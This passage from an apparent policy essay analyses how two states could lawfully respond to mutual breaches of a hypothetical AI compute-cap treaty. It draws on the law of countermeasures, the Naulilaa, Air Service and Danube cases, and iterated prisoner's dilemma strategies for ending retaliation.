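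Russia's position was that neither party had any remaining obligations under New START, including its core provisions (quoted in TASS 2026). A few days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov nevertheless said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did (PBS, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* quotes an American warning that the United States could expand its forces if the president ordered it.

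No formal talks have followed. At Shenzhen in November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon (Interfax, *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*).

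Now that New START has expired, neither government breaches it by deploying more warheads, and neither can require the other to resume inspections under it. The American measures were easy to reverse while the treaty lasted, but the dispute was still unresolved when it expired. A compute treaty with a fixed term could have the same problem, especially if a party only had to wait a year or two for its obligations to end.

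### Acts that a state can undo

Refusing a test visit is usually reversible, because A can readmit B's testers later and add the missed visits to the usual four a year. But a visit meant to examine a model before its release loses much of its value once millions of people are using the model. The International Law Commission gives a similar example, in which notice of an activity is worthless after the activity has taken place. A could make a refusal more reversible by delaying the model's release until the visit had happened.

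Halting chip licences is also largely reversible. If A normally licensed the 100,000 chips evenly through the year, a four-month halt would leave it owing about 33,000, which it could add to the following months' licences. B would still lose the use of those chips in the meantime, and better ones might come out before it received them. Some lasting loss is acceptable because the duty to choose a reversible measure applies only as far as possible.

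Completing a training run above the cap is much harder to undo. B could delete the model, but its engineers would keep what they had learned, and B might already have used the model's answers to train other models. A would also struggle to confirm that no copy remained.

B could argue that its run was reversible because Article 49 refers to resuming "performance of the obligations", and B could observe the cap the next time. But the International Law Commission says that countermeasures should not create new situations that the state taking them cannot rectify, whatever the other side does. Once the model existed, B would still have had the benefit of its breach even if A had readmitted every tester.

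### B's run and A's stoppage

The table applies every condition except proportionality to B's April run and to A's decision in May to stop all visits and chip licences.

| Condition | B's run in April | A's stoppage in May |
|---|---|---|
| A prior wrong by the other state | Only if A's February refusals were unlawful | Yes, unless B's run was itself lawful |
| Aim of compliance or reparation | Doubtful | Possible, if A sought reparation |
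| Demand to comply | None known | None known |
| Notice and offer to negotiate | None known | None known |
| Right target | Yes | Yes |
| No force or other forbidden means | Met | Met |
| Dispute procedures kept open | The treaty has none | The treaty has none |
| Reversible as far as possible | No | Mostly |
| Able to end once the other side complies | No, the run was complete | Yes |

B's run is not a lawful countermeasure even if A invented the leak. The duty to choose a reversible measure is not absolute, but B had an obvious reversible option, which was to refuse A's testers until A readmitted B's. B's purpose is also doubtful, because the run may have begun before the breach B claimed to be answering. In April B called the run a reply, but that does not show that B had demanded compliance beforehand, when A could still have prevented the run by complying.

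A's stoppage could be lawful if it is not too large, but the known facts are not enough to defend it. A would also have to show that it demanded reparation, announced the stoppage and offered talks. It would have to say what remedy it wants from B, because the run is over and B can no longer stop it. Otherwise B would have no way to end the stoppage, which would look like punishment. A's notice of termination in June weakens its defence further, because a government trying to leave a treaty cannot easily claim to be enforcing it.

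A's position also depends on whether its refusals in February were lawful. If they were, A had committed no breach before it responded to B's wrong. If they were not, A was the first wrongdoer and has to rely on the unsettled right to respond to an unlawful reply. Even if it could rely on that right, A would still owe B the two visits it had wrongly refused, and could not justify those refusals as a response to a run that came later.

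### Pressure that breaks no duty

These conditions do not apply to retorsion, because it breaks no legal obligation. A state may cut voluntary aid, limit diplomatic contacts or impose an embargo that no agreement forbids, even if the other state has done nothing wrong and has received no demand or notice. A could refuse to license any chips beyond the promised 100,000, or end research exchanges it had never promised to continue. B could withdraw any cooperation it had offered voluntarily.

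Before taking countermeasures, each government would have to check its other agreements. When Argentina took control of part of the Falkland Islands in 1982, European states temporarily banned imports of Argentine goods. The International Law Commission notes that the ban conflicted with world trade rules and that governments disputed whether a security exception covered it. An embargo on chips could raise the same issue, even if the AI treaty did not mention chips.

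A gave up much of its freedom to withhold chips as pressure when it promised them in the treaty. A government that has made no such promise can stop export licences as retorsion, subject to its trade commitments, and restore them whenever it likes. But A has to justify withholding any of the 100,000 promised chips as a lawful countermeasure, and B can challenge every step.

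## How large a response may be

Article 51 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility requires every countermeasure to be proportionate. Even if State A had demanded reparation, given notice and offered talks in May, its stoppage might still have been too large to be lawful. The same is true of State B's run.

Governments accept the proportionality limit more readily than most other limits on countermeasures. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, the United States thought the conditions for countermeasures other than necessity and proportionality were "far from clear". In 2002 the World Trade Organization's appeal body called the proportionality rule in Article 51 a recognised principle of customary law.

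### What Article 51 compares

A countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and "the rights in question". The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* contains this rule, the International Law Commission's commentary on it, and later decisions that cite it.

The injury is the harm the wrong did to the state that suffered it. If A's February refusals were wrongful, B's injury was the loss of 20 days of testing and whatever its testers would have learned. Gravity is the seriousness of the breach, so a run 50 percent over the cap is more serious than one 1 percent over. The Commission reads "the rights in question" broadly to include the rights of both the state that committed the wrong and its victim, and a tribunal may also consider other states that the response affects.

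An earlier draft, from 1996, was more permissive, saying only that a countermeasure must not be "out of proportion" to the gravity and effects of the wrong. The Commission later chose positive wording because it feared that a negative test would leave too much room for abuse. A therefore has to show that its response roughly corresponds to B's breach, whereas under the draft it could have defended a somewhat larger response.

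A response need not suspend the same duty that was breached. The commentary in *Countermeasures* points out that the injured state may have no matching duty to withhold, as B has none when A stops licensing chips. However, a response is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same duty or a closely related one. Before he became the Commission's drafter, Crawford (1994) called answering one breach with another "a crude and unhappy way" of responding, especially when the second breach need not relate directly to the first.

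A response can be too large for the injury even if nothing smaller would make a stubborn government comply. The Commission says that proportionality limits even measures that serve a proper purpose, and that a clearly excessive measure may show that the real purpose was punishment.

Proportionality works differently in self-defence. Lawyers usually measure defensive force against what a state needs to stop an armed attack, so the defender may sometimes use more force than the attacker did. A state taking countermeasures has no such allowance, because Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires countermeasures to be commensurate with the injury suffered.

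### Six attacks after three deaths

In October 1914 Portugal was neutral in the First World War, and its colony of Angola bordered German South West Africa, now Namibia. A German official named Schultze-Jena went to the border to arrange food imports and a postal route. His interpreter barely spoke Portuguese. On 19 October, at the Portuguese fort of Naulilaa, the two sides misunderstood each other about where Schultze-Jena should go next, and his party mounted their horses to leave. A Portuguese lieutenant seized his bridle. According to every eyewitness except the interpreter, Schultze-Jena then pointed his carbine at the lieutenant, who ordered his men to fire. Schultze-Jena and two German officers died.

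Over the next two months German troops attacked six Portuguese forts and posts, ending with Naulilaa. Portugal claimed compensation after the war. *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929) is the text of the award that three Swiss arbitrators, Alois de Meuron, Robert Guex and Robert Fazy, made in July 1928.

Germany defended the attacks as reprisals, the older term for countermeasures, which then included the use of force. The arbitrators rejected this defence on three grounds. First, Portugal had committed no wrong, since the deaths resulted from misunderstandings and a gesture that the lieutenant could take for a threat. Second, Germany had made no demand, since the radio messages it relied on only passed the news between German posts. Third, the six attacks were obviously disproportionate to the incident. The arbitrators also rejected Germany's argument that any excess was excusable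 and would not make it responsible.

The arbitrators noted that some recent authors no longer required a reprisal to be proportionate, so they applied a minimal test. They held that even if the law did not require a reprisal to roughly match the act that prompted it, the law must forbid one out of all proportion to that act. The award is therefore most useful against extreme responses, and offers little help in a dispute over whether A should have held back 20,000 chips or 50,000.

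### Flights from California to Paris

A 1946 agreement and a later exchange of notes allowed American airlines to fly from the West Coast to Paris via London. In February 1978 Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) announced six such flights a week in each direction, on which passengers would change in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. France refused permission because the agreement covered changes of aircraft only in French and American territory. Pan Am flew anyway. On 3 May French police surrounded its aircraft at Orly airport, and the captain had to return to London with his passengers still on board.

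The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. On 31 May its aviation regulator ordered a halt to Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles for as long as France barred Pan Am's service. The order was due to take effect on 12 July but never did, because on 11 July the two governments signed an arbitration agreement that let Pan Am operate up to 95 London–Paris flights each way in the meantime.

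In the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), the tribunal held by two votes to one that US airlines could change aircraft in London. It also advised unanimously that the United States had been entitled to act as it did, though this advice was not binding.

The American response affected half as many flights as the French measure, but the International Law Commission considered its economic effect rather more severe. The tribunal did not choose between these two comparisons. It thought that comparing the airlines' losses would not be enough, because France had taken a position of principle that mattered to American air policy and to agreements with many other countries. Given that principle, the response did not appear "clearly disproportionate" to the tribunal. Neither government had supplied the evidence for a firmer finding, and the tribunal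 observed that judging proportionality "can at best be accomplished by approximation".

One arbitrator, Paul Reuter, accepted that principles count but wanted to weigh them by their probable effects. He still had serious doubts that the American measures were proportionate. His caution is sensible, since almost any government can present its grievance as a matter of principle, and that claim could justify a response of any size unless its practical effects are considered.

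### Taking control of a shared river

In the dispute over the Danube dams, Slovakia argued as a fallback that diverting the river was a lawful countermeasure. The International Court of Justice rejected this defence in paragraphs 82 to 87 of its 1997 judgment. It found that the diversion responded to an earlier wrong by Hungary, was directed at Hungary, and followed a demand that Hungary meet its obligations, but was disproportionate.

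The Court assessed Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube by the right it took from Hungary, without weighing the two states' losses against each other in money or in water. Czechoslovakia's injury was substantial, and earlier in the judgment the Court acknowledged the vast investments and the considerable losses that would follow if the system stood unused. The Court quoted a 1929 judgment on the River Oder, which held that all the states along a navigable river have equal rights to use it, and said modern law had strengthened this principle for other uses of rivers. By taking control of a shared resource on its own, Czechoslovakia had deprived Hungary of its equitable and reasonable share of the Danube, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz region. Hungary had once agreed to a diversion, but as part of a joint project, and its consent did not cover a unilateral diversion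 "of this magnitude".

Czechoslovakia had diverted 80 to 90 percent of the water, and the court did not say how much it could lawfully have taken. The court's use of the word "magnitude" suggests that a smaller diversion might have been lawful, but its emphasis on sole control suggests that it might not have been.

A could argue that B did something similar when it unilaterally set aside a limit that both states had agreed to share. The comparison is imperfect because A's right to a limit on B's models comes only from the treaty, so A would have to rely on how important that limit is to the treaty.

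### Harm done or aim pursued

Lawyers disagree about what a response must be proportionate to. *Proportionality of sanctions* (Tilahun, 2025) describes the basic test as equivalence to the injury, adjusted for the gravity of the wrong and the rights affected. Other lawyers consider a response proportionate if it is no larger than its aim requires.

The second view gained support as ideas about countermeasures changed. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, who drafted the Commission's articles in the early 1990s, treated countermeasures as a way to obtain reparation or compliance instead of as sanctions, according to a post on Völkerrechtsblog. It is then natural to ask whether a countermeasure is the right size for that purpose. In trade law, *World Trade Organization Remedies and the Assessment of Proportionality* (Sebastian 2007) discusses two standards, equivalence and appropriateness.

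Tribunals have not settled how large a countermeasure may be. In 2007 arbitrators heard a claim by Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle over the tax that Mexico defended as a countermeasure. They judged the tax by its aim, finding it disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued American compliance by other means, without impairing the protection of investors. In 2009 the arbitrator in a dispute over American cotton subsidies noted that the Commission's articles distinguish the purpose of a countermeasure from its permitted level. The earlier Air Service tribunal had described the aim differently, as restoring equality between the parties and encouraging them to keep negotiating.

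Measuring by harm gives both sides a limit they can roughly predict, but the permitted response may be too weak to work. The American countermeasures under New START closely matched Russia's breaches but did not end them. Measuring by aim can permit too much, because the longer a government holds out, the more pressure its opponent may apply. A rich state that hardly notices the loss of 20,000 chips would face a much larger response than a poor state would for the same breach. A government can also easily restate its aim. The Air Service tribunal could not tell whether the United States had wanted economic reciprocity, a faster settlement or a warning to other countries, and remarked that the scope of the American action looked different depending on the aim.

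Article 51 favours harm as the main test, because it refers to the injury and does not mention the aim. The aim still matters, since a response that achieves nothing, or goes far beyond what compliance requires, is hard to defend as a countermeasure. The aim can reduce the permitted response but should not increase it. A has no good reason to hold back 100,000 chips if holding back 10,000 would persuade B to make reparation. Nor is A entitled to impose a complete embargo just because B would ignore anything less.

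*Proportionality in International Law* is more optimistic about the state of the law. Based on the practice of institutions that review countermeasures, it finds a high degree of agreement emerging on how to assess them. That may be true of the easier cases, but Tilahun points to two harder ones: wrongs that nobody can quantify, and countermeasures that last so long that their harm builds up. A dispute over AI models could involve both.

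### Counting visits, computation and chips

B's run exceeded the cap by 5 x 10^26 FLOP, or 50 percent. Because of A's refusals in February, B lost two of its four visits, or 20 of its 40 test days, which is also 50 percent. The match is a coincidence, because the first figure is a share of the limit on a single run and the second is a share of a year's visits. If the treaty had allowed eight visits a year, B would have lost the same 20 days to the refusals, but they would have been 25 percent of its test days.

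Chips are easier to compare with a training run because they produce computation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 8.64 x 10^19 in a day. If A withheld 100,000 of them for a year, B would lose at most:

100,000 x 8.64 x 10^19 x 365 ≈ 3.15 x 10^27 FLOP

That would be 6.3 times the excess if the chips ran at full speed. At the usual utilisation of 20 to 60 percent, B would lose between 1.3 and 3.8 times the excess, and about as much again in each further year without the chips.

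The table compares several possible responses. It assumes 40 percent utilisation for the withheld chips.

| Response | Size | Compared with the breach it answers |
|---|---|---|
| B refuses two of A's visits | 20 test days | Equal to the 20 days B lost |
| B refuses all four of A's visits | 40 test days | Twice what B lost |
| B exceeds the cap by half | 5 x 10^26 FLOP | No common unit with 20 test days |
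| A licenses 40,000 chips a year late | 5 x 10^26 FLOP | About equal to B's excess |
| A withholds 100,000 chips for a year | 1.26 x 10^27 FLOP | About 2.5 times B's excess |
| B limits its next run to 0.5 x 10^27 FLOP | 5 x 10^26 FLOP | Equal to B's excess |

Refusing two visits is the easiest response to defend, because it concerns the same duty that A broke, takes the same number of days from A and leaves the cap unchanged. Even refusing all four visits might count as an approximate match if A had shown no sign of relenting.

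B's run is much harder to justify, because B responded to the loss of 20 test days by breaking the treaty's central limit. B's best argument, following the Air Service award, would be that A had claimed a right to cancel inspections whenever it made an accusation, and that this threatened the whole system of test visits. A tribunal might accept that the principle was important and still find the run too large a response.

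A's stoppage in May was a response to a more serious breach, so it could justifiably be larger. Delaying 40,000 chips by a year would be defensible as a rough match. A complete stoppage is harder to defend, because A also cancelled B's two remaining visits, and a tribunal would have to judge the visits and the chips together. The stoppage also had no end date. B's excess stays at 5 x 10^26 FLOP while B's losses from the stoppage grow, so a measure that was proportionate in May might not be by the following spring.

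Only B can carry out the last response in the table, a deduction from its own cap, but A could ask for it as reparation and hold back some chips until B agreed. The deduction would need careful wording because the treaty limits each run, not the total. If B promised only a lower cap on its "next run", it could use a small run it had planned anyway, then train another model at the full 10^27. A would do better to ask for a lower cap on every run for a fixed period.

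### Where the counting fails

These figures compare amounts of compute, which do not directly measure A's loss. When B exceeded the cap, A lost the assurance that B would stay within it, and perhaps some ground in a technological competition. If each equal step in capability took ten times as much compute as the last, a run 50 percent above the cap would gain B only about 0.18 of a step, the base-10 logarithm of 1.5.

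Even a small lead could matter a great deal, though, if B used the model to help build its successor. B would then keep part of the advantage after A had resumed every shipment. But A's developers might instead catch up within weeks through better algorithms, without breaking the cap. A's injury would then be smaller, even though the 5 x 10^26 FLOP would be the same.

A lost test visit is just as hard to value, because nobody knows what the testers would have found. B has lost little if they would have examined a minor update, but it has lost a warning it badly needed if they would have found that a new model could break into its power grid.

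Counting can mislead most when the rule protects both sides from a common danger. Suppose A answered B's run with its own run of 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP. The two breaches would match, but there would be two models above the limit instead of one. If such models are dangerous, A's response would add to the injury it was meant to answer, and other states would share the risk. The Commission's commentary allows a tribunal to take those states into account. Withholding chips avoids this problem and may slow B's next large run. But it burdens companies and researchers in B that had nothing to do with the April run, and a tribunal could consider that too, since the rights in question include B's.

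Reuter's approach offers a partial solution. A tribunal could ask each government for evidence of probable effects, such as what the model could do that earlier models could not, or which release the testers from B had been due to examine. Much of that evidence would be secret, and the tribunal might end up with an approximation as rough as the one in 1978.

### When the responding state is also in breach

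Article 51 does not mention the conduct of the state that takes the countermeasure. The closest authority is a passing remark in the Naulilaa award. In August 1914, two months before the deaths at the fort, the commander of a post in German East Africa attacked the Portuguese post at Maziua, in Mozambique, because he wrongly believed that Portugal was at war with Germany. His men killed the head of the post and a local woman. Germany later accepted responsibility in principle. *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* says that this incident called for "une certaine modération", a degree of restraint, when Germany responded at Naulilaa.

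The remark supports the idea that a state's own breach reduces what it may do in response to another's. But the arbitrators said they did not need the point to decide the case, and they did not explain how much restraint was due. The Danube judgment held that Hungary's breach did not forfeit its basic right to a fair share of the river, so a state facing a response is still protected by proportionality even if it has done wrong. The Court did not consider whether a state in breach must respond more mildly than an innocent one.

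If A's February refusals were wrongful, its response in May should have been smaller, but how much smaller can't be found by subtraction, because one side's breach is measured in test days and the other's in computation. The answer would be fairly simple if both breaches concerned the same duty. For example, if A had wrongly refused two visits and B had replied by refusing three, A could plausibly complain about only the third and refuse one more in return.

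No known decision gives a method for setting off one breach against another when judging the size of a countermeasure. Setting off compensation claims is a separate exercise, in which both losses can at least be expressed in money. A tribunal could measure each response only against the breach it answers and leave the responding state's own breach to a separate claim. This is closest to the wording of Article 51, but it lets a state that broke the treaty first respond as fully as one that had always complied. The tribunal could instead reduce A's permitted response to reflect A's own breach. That seems fairer and fits the remark about Maziua, but the tribunal would have to decide how many chips are equivalent to two cancelled visits, and the treaty contains no formula for this.

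## Why retaliation continues and what ends it

A proportionate response can still prolong a dispute. If State A and State B both answer every breach with an equal one, each response gives the other side a new reason to retaliate. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the treaty between A and B, cooperating means keeping the terms and defecting means breaking one.

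### How one mistake becomes a feud

In the usual version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who meet only once will both defect and get 1 point each. If they expect to meet many more times, cooperating can earn more points overall, because each can punish a defection in a later round.

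The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which won two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two such players cooperate as long as neither makes a mistake.

Suppose B defects by accident in round 2. In round 3, A copies that defection, while B copies A's earlier cooperation. They swap roles in round 4 and keep swapping, so each gets 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 per round. Another mistake will eventually break the pattern. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect until one of them cooperates by mistake.

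If each player errs with a small probability e, a mistake by one or the other occurs in about 2e of the rounds. Any mistake during mutual cooperation or mutual defection starts the alternation. A mistake during the alternation is equally likely to lead to either of the other two patterns. For these movements to balance over time, the players must spend half their rounds alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. The alternation consists of two states, one in which only A defects and one in which only B does, so each of the four possible states takes up a quarter of the rounds. The average payoff is:

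(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

Wu and Axelrod (1995), citing earlier work by Molander, point out in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two players who tossed coins would do just as well. Making mistakes rarer doesn't help in the long run. Each pattern lasts about 50 rounds with an error rate of 1 percent and about 500 with 0.1 percent, but its share of the rounds stays the same.

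This calculation assumes that a player who means to defect may also cooperate by accident. Between states, accidents more often turn intended cooperation into defection, for example when a company exceeds a limit its government meant to keep. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2024) shows that if accidents happen only in this direction, a second one during the alternation leaves both tit-for-tat players defecting permanently, and the average payoff falls towards 1.

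### Forgiving some defections

A player using generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random and punishes the rest. Too much forgiveness would make cheating profitable. *Overview of past Tournaments*, part of the documentation for a software library named after Axelrod, sets the share to forgive at the smaller of two numbers:

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

T is the payoff for defecting alone (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating alone (0). The formula takes the smaller of 1/3 and 1/2, so the player forgives one defection in three.

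Both numbers come from calculating when defection stops gaining points. A player who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points immediately, but loses 3 in the next round if the other player punishes the defection. If the other player forgives a share g of defections, the expected loss is 3(1 − g), which is at least as large as the gain only if g is at most 1/3. A player who defects in every round gets 5 points when forgiven and 1 when punished. This averages more than the 3 points per round from mutual cooperation only if g is above 1/2.

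If both players forgive a third of defections, one accident leads on average to two more defections before they return to cooperation. If they forgive only a tenth, it leads to nine more. As accidents become rarer, the average payoff for two generous players approaches 3, while the average for two strict players stays at 2.25. The philosopher Patrick Grim reports a 1992 simulation by Nowak and Sigmund in which generous tit-for-tat prevailed over the strict version when moves were subject to random error.

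States can also be generous by choosing a smaller response, which the basic game does not allow. In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, a collection of his essays, Axelrod recalls suggesting that a player answer a defection with somewhat less than the provocation. If A cancelled 20 test days and each later reply were half the size of the one before, the next cancellations would be 10, 5 and 2.5 days, and the total would stay below 40. If each reply instead equalled the one before, the total could grow without limit, even though each reply might satisfy the legal test of proportionality.

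### Accepting one punishment

A player using contrite tit-for-tat is always content, provoked or contrite. A content player cooperates. If the other player defects, it becomes provoked and defects until the other player cooperates. If it defects by accident, it becomes contrite and keeps cooperating even if the other player punishes the accident. Once the contrite player has cooperated successfully, it is content again.

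The table compares this strategy with ordinary tit-for-tat after the same accident by B. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and A's move and points come first.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Points | Contrite tit-for-tat | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 (B's accident) | C, D | 0, 5 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 3 | D, C | 5, 0 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 4 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, C | 3, 3 |
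| 5 | D, C | 5, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 |

The strategies start to differ in round 4, when a contrite B does not retaliate against A's punishment. Because of the accident, each player has received 5 points over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6.

Contrition corrects only a player's own mistakes, while generosity can correct a mistake by either side. If a contrite player meets an ordinary tit-for-tat player who defects by accident, the contrite player punishes the defection, the other retaliates, and the feud continues.

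### Tests on computers and people

Wu and Axelrod tested both strategies against the 63 entries in Axelrod's second tournament. Games lasted 151 moves on average, and each intended move had a 1 percent chance of turning into its opposite. Generous tit-for-tat, set to forgive a tenth of defections, scored higher than all 63 entries, and contrite tit-for-tat scored higher than all but five.

They then ran a simulation over 2,000 generations, in which strategies that scored well became more common. Contrite tit-for-tat took the lead by the thousandth generation and ended with 97 percent of the population, while the generous version faded after some early success. Wu and Axelrod concluded that generosity works better against players who have not adapted to mistakes, because it corrects those players' errors, and that contrition works better once most players can correct their own.

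These rankings depend on which strategies take part. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the field of 63 strategies and found it unusually favourable to tit-for-tat. The best of the original entries came only 16th in a much larger tournament, according to *A new preprint* (2025), a summary of that work. The summary still recommends generosity where mistakes are common.

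Forgiveness can also attract exploitation. At a conference in 1988, Axelrod had an American and a Soviet security specialist play nine rounds in which each move had a one-in-six chance of being reversed. The American, Catherine Kelleher, defected six times. Her opponent, Sergei Blagovolin, defected four times and attributed most of her defections to error. She said afterwards that she had expected him to do so and had defected deliberately. She won by 25 points to 15, but Axelrod calculated that they would have scored 27 and 22 if both had used tit-for-tat and been contrite about their own errors.

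*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) studied the same problem with 384 paid volunteers at Harvard. Each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another with the same partner. Participants learned when their own move had been randomly reversed, but not when their partner's had. Cooperating cost a player something and gave the partner a larger benefit. The table shows the results when the benefit was four times the cost.

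| Chance of a reversed move | Cooperation in all rounds | Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were slower to retaliate when a defection might have been an accident. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that, with a one-in-eight error rate, a player who retaliated only after two defections in a row would earn about 29.7 points per partner, compared with 21.0 for one who always defected. Nearly a quarter of participants seemed to always defect anyway, perhaps because people who never try cooperating don't learn what it would earn them. FORRT's catalogue of repeated experiments lists one successful replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

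Participants cooperated less when cooperation offered less. When its benefit was only 1.5 times its cost, they cooperated in 32 percent of rounds, and always defecting earned the most. Forgiveness will therefore not save an agreement that gives its parties little. The participants were also individuals playing for about 22 dollars a session, whereas a government has to answer to domestic rivals who may call patience weakness.

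### A legal rule that resembles contrition

Contrite tit-for-tat resembles the legal rule against answering a lawful countermeasure with another breach. Under both, the first wrongdoer accepts a limited response, the injured side does no wrong by responding, and the response stops once the wrongdoer complies. This comparison is an inference, since Wu and Axelrod do not discuss the law. Herrera and Kydd come closest to making it when they observe that the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures help identify which defections justify retaliation.

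The law requires more of the injured side, which must normally demand compliance before retaliating and may choose not to respond at all. It also treats punishment and reparation separately. In the game, A's 5 points in round 3 make up for its 0 in round 2, so punishing B also compensates A. A real countermeasure may harm B greatly without giving A anything, and B would still owe reparation.

Both rules work only if the parties agree on which side should accept the other's response. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that contrite tit-for-tat needs public information about each player's standing, meaning whether that player's latest defection was justified. A court could supply that information, but the treaty between A and B does not provide for one.

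Contrition could still settle an admitted accident. If a company in B overshot the cap by 5 percent and B reported it, A could briefly delay a few thousand chips and B could accept the delay. Neither side would doubt which breach came first.

### When each side thinks the other moved first

If B complied with the cap but A's estimate wrongly put the run above it, A punishes what it believes was a breach. B knows it complied, so it sees A's punishment as an unprovoked breach and retaliates. Herrera and Kydd show that two contrite players then alternate in retaliation, as ordinary tit-for-tat players do. Each believes it is in good standing and the other owes it contrition.

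A and B are in this position because each thinks it is the one responding. Better monitoring would help with only part of the problem. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors inside laboratories and data centres could make unapproved runs extremely hard to hide. But even a complete record of B's run would not settle whether its testers leaked anything, or whether a leak justified refusing the next visits.

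Herrera and Kydd looked for strategies that can end a feud without agreement on who started it. One of them, Don't Look Back in Anger, retaliates when the other player defects alone, unless the player using it defected alone in the round before. In that case, the two defections cancel out. The strategy also returns to cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection.

Herrera and Kydd ran a tournament with nine strategies, in which accidents and misperceptions each occurred 10 percent of the time. Each player got 5 points for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. Two contrite players averaged 2.17, barely more than if they had never cooperated, while two players using Don't Look Back in Anger averaged 3.89. This new strategy did badly against a player who always defected, scoring 1.67 to that player's 3.18. Herrera and Kydd had designed it for these conditions and chosen payoffs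 that rewarded a return to cooperation, so the ranking might change in another tournament.

Their historical example is US-China relations after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. American leaders saw an attack on peaceful demonstrators, and Chinese leaders saw a Western plot against their government. The United States imposed sanctions, and in 1993 President Clinton tied China's trade status to its human rights record. China did not meet his conditions, and Clinton dropped the link a year later. The case shows that two governments can resume cooperation while each still blames the other. It is weaker evidence that limited punishment works, because the United States gave up its demands without China meeting them.

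### When a lead could end the game

All these strategies depend on the other side being able to respond later. A forgiven share of one third is safe only if another round is practically certain. If the chance of another round is w, the expected loss from cheating once falls to 3w(1 − g), and the largest safe share becomes 1 − 2/(3w). That share is about 26 percent when w is 0.9, 17 percent when w is 0.8, and zero when w is two thirds. If w is any lower, even strict tit-for-tat cannot deter a single defection.

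A breach might end the game by giving one side a decisive lead. Goldstein and Salib, who argue in Lawfare that racing for AI supremacy is a mistake, accept that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance. Against a strict tit-for-tat player with w at 0.9, cheating once gains 2 points and loses 2.7 to expected punishment, a net loss of 0.7. If a decisive lead were worth 100 points more than continuing to play, any chance above 0.7 percent of gaining it would make cheating worthwhile. Later punishment could not offset such a lead, because the loser might no longer be able to punish anyone.

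The repeated game is therefore a better guide to small breaches than to large ones. Two cancelled visits are unlikely to decide a technological race. Four visits a year also give A and B regular chances to start again without agreeing about the leak. B's run is a harder case. Training at 1.5 times the cap probably gained B only a small step in capability, so A could safely limit its response and set a clear end to it. If B had trained at ten times the cap, A could not have safely treated the run as a possible accident and waited for a second one before responding.

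## The duty to negotiate and what a joint remedy contains

Two governments that disagree about who broke a treaty first can settle the dispute without answering that question by negotiating a joint remedy, a settlement that deals with both breaches and restores the agreement's purpose. International law sometimes requires them to try, but it imposes no general duty to negotiate.

### Where a duty to negotiate comes from

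Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879. In 2013 it asked the International Court of Justice to order Chile to negotiate over sovereign access to the Pacific, relying on decades of talks, diplomatic notes and Chilean statements. The Court rejected the claim in 2018 by twelve votes to three. It held that states can bind themselves to negotiate, but only if they show an intention to be bound, and that repeated discussions do not create a duty to continue them. The United Nations Charter requires states to settle their disputes peacefully but leaves the method to them. Years of friendly dialogue about AI would therefore not oblige State A and State B to negotiate. That obligation needs a more specific source, and there are four candidates.

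A treaty may itself contain a duty to negotiate, but the one between A and B does not, because it has no clause on breach.

Good faith is a possible substitute. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to perform a treaty in good faith obliged Hungary and Slovakia to find an agreed solution within the treaty, and that the treaty's purpose should prevail over its literal application. But the two states had already promised to negotiate, and their treaty relied on a joint plan that they had often amended. A compute cap is a fixed number, so it leaves less to adjust. Good faith probably obliges A and B at least to answer each other's proposals for repairing the treaty, though a tribunal might not require more.

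A state must normally offer talks before taking countermeasures. If A makes no offer, its countermeasure is defective, but B does not break this rule by declining an offer. If A instead gives notice of termination and B objects, both must seek a settlement.

Finally, a court can order negotiations. Hungary and Slovakia took their dispute to the Court under a 1993 special agreement. Article 5 of that agreement required them to start negotiating how to carry out the judgment as soon as they received it, and allowed either to request an additional judgment if they had not agreed within six months. A and B have no such agreement, so neither can count on a court order.

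### What counts as negotiating

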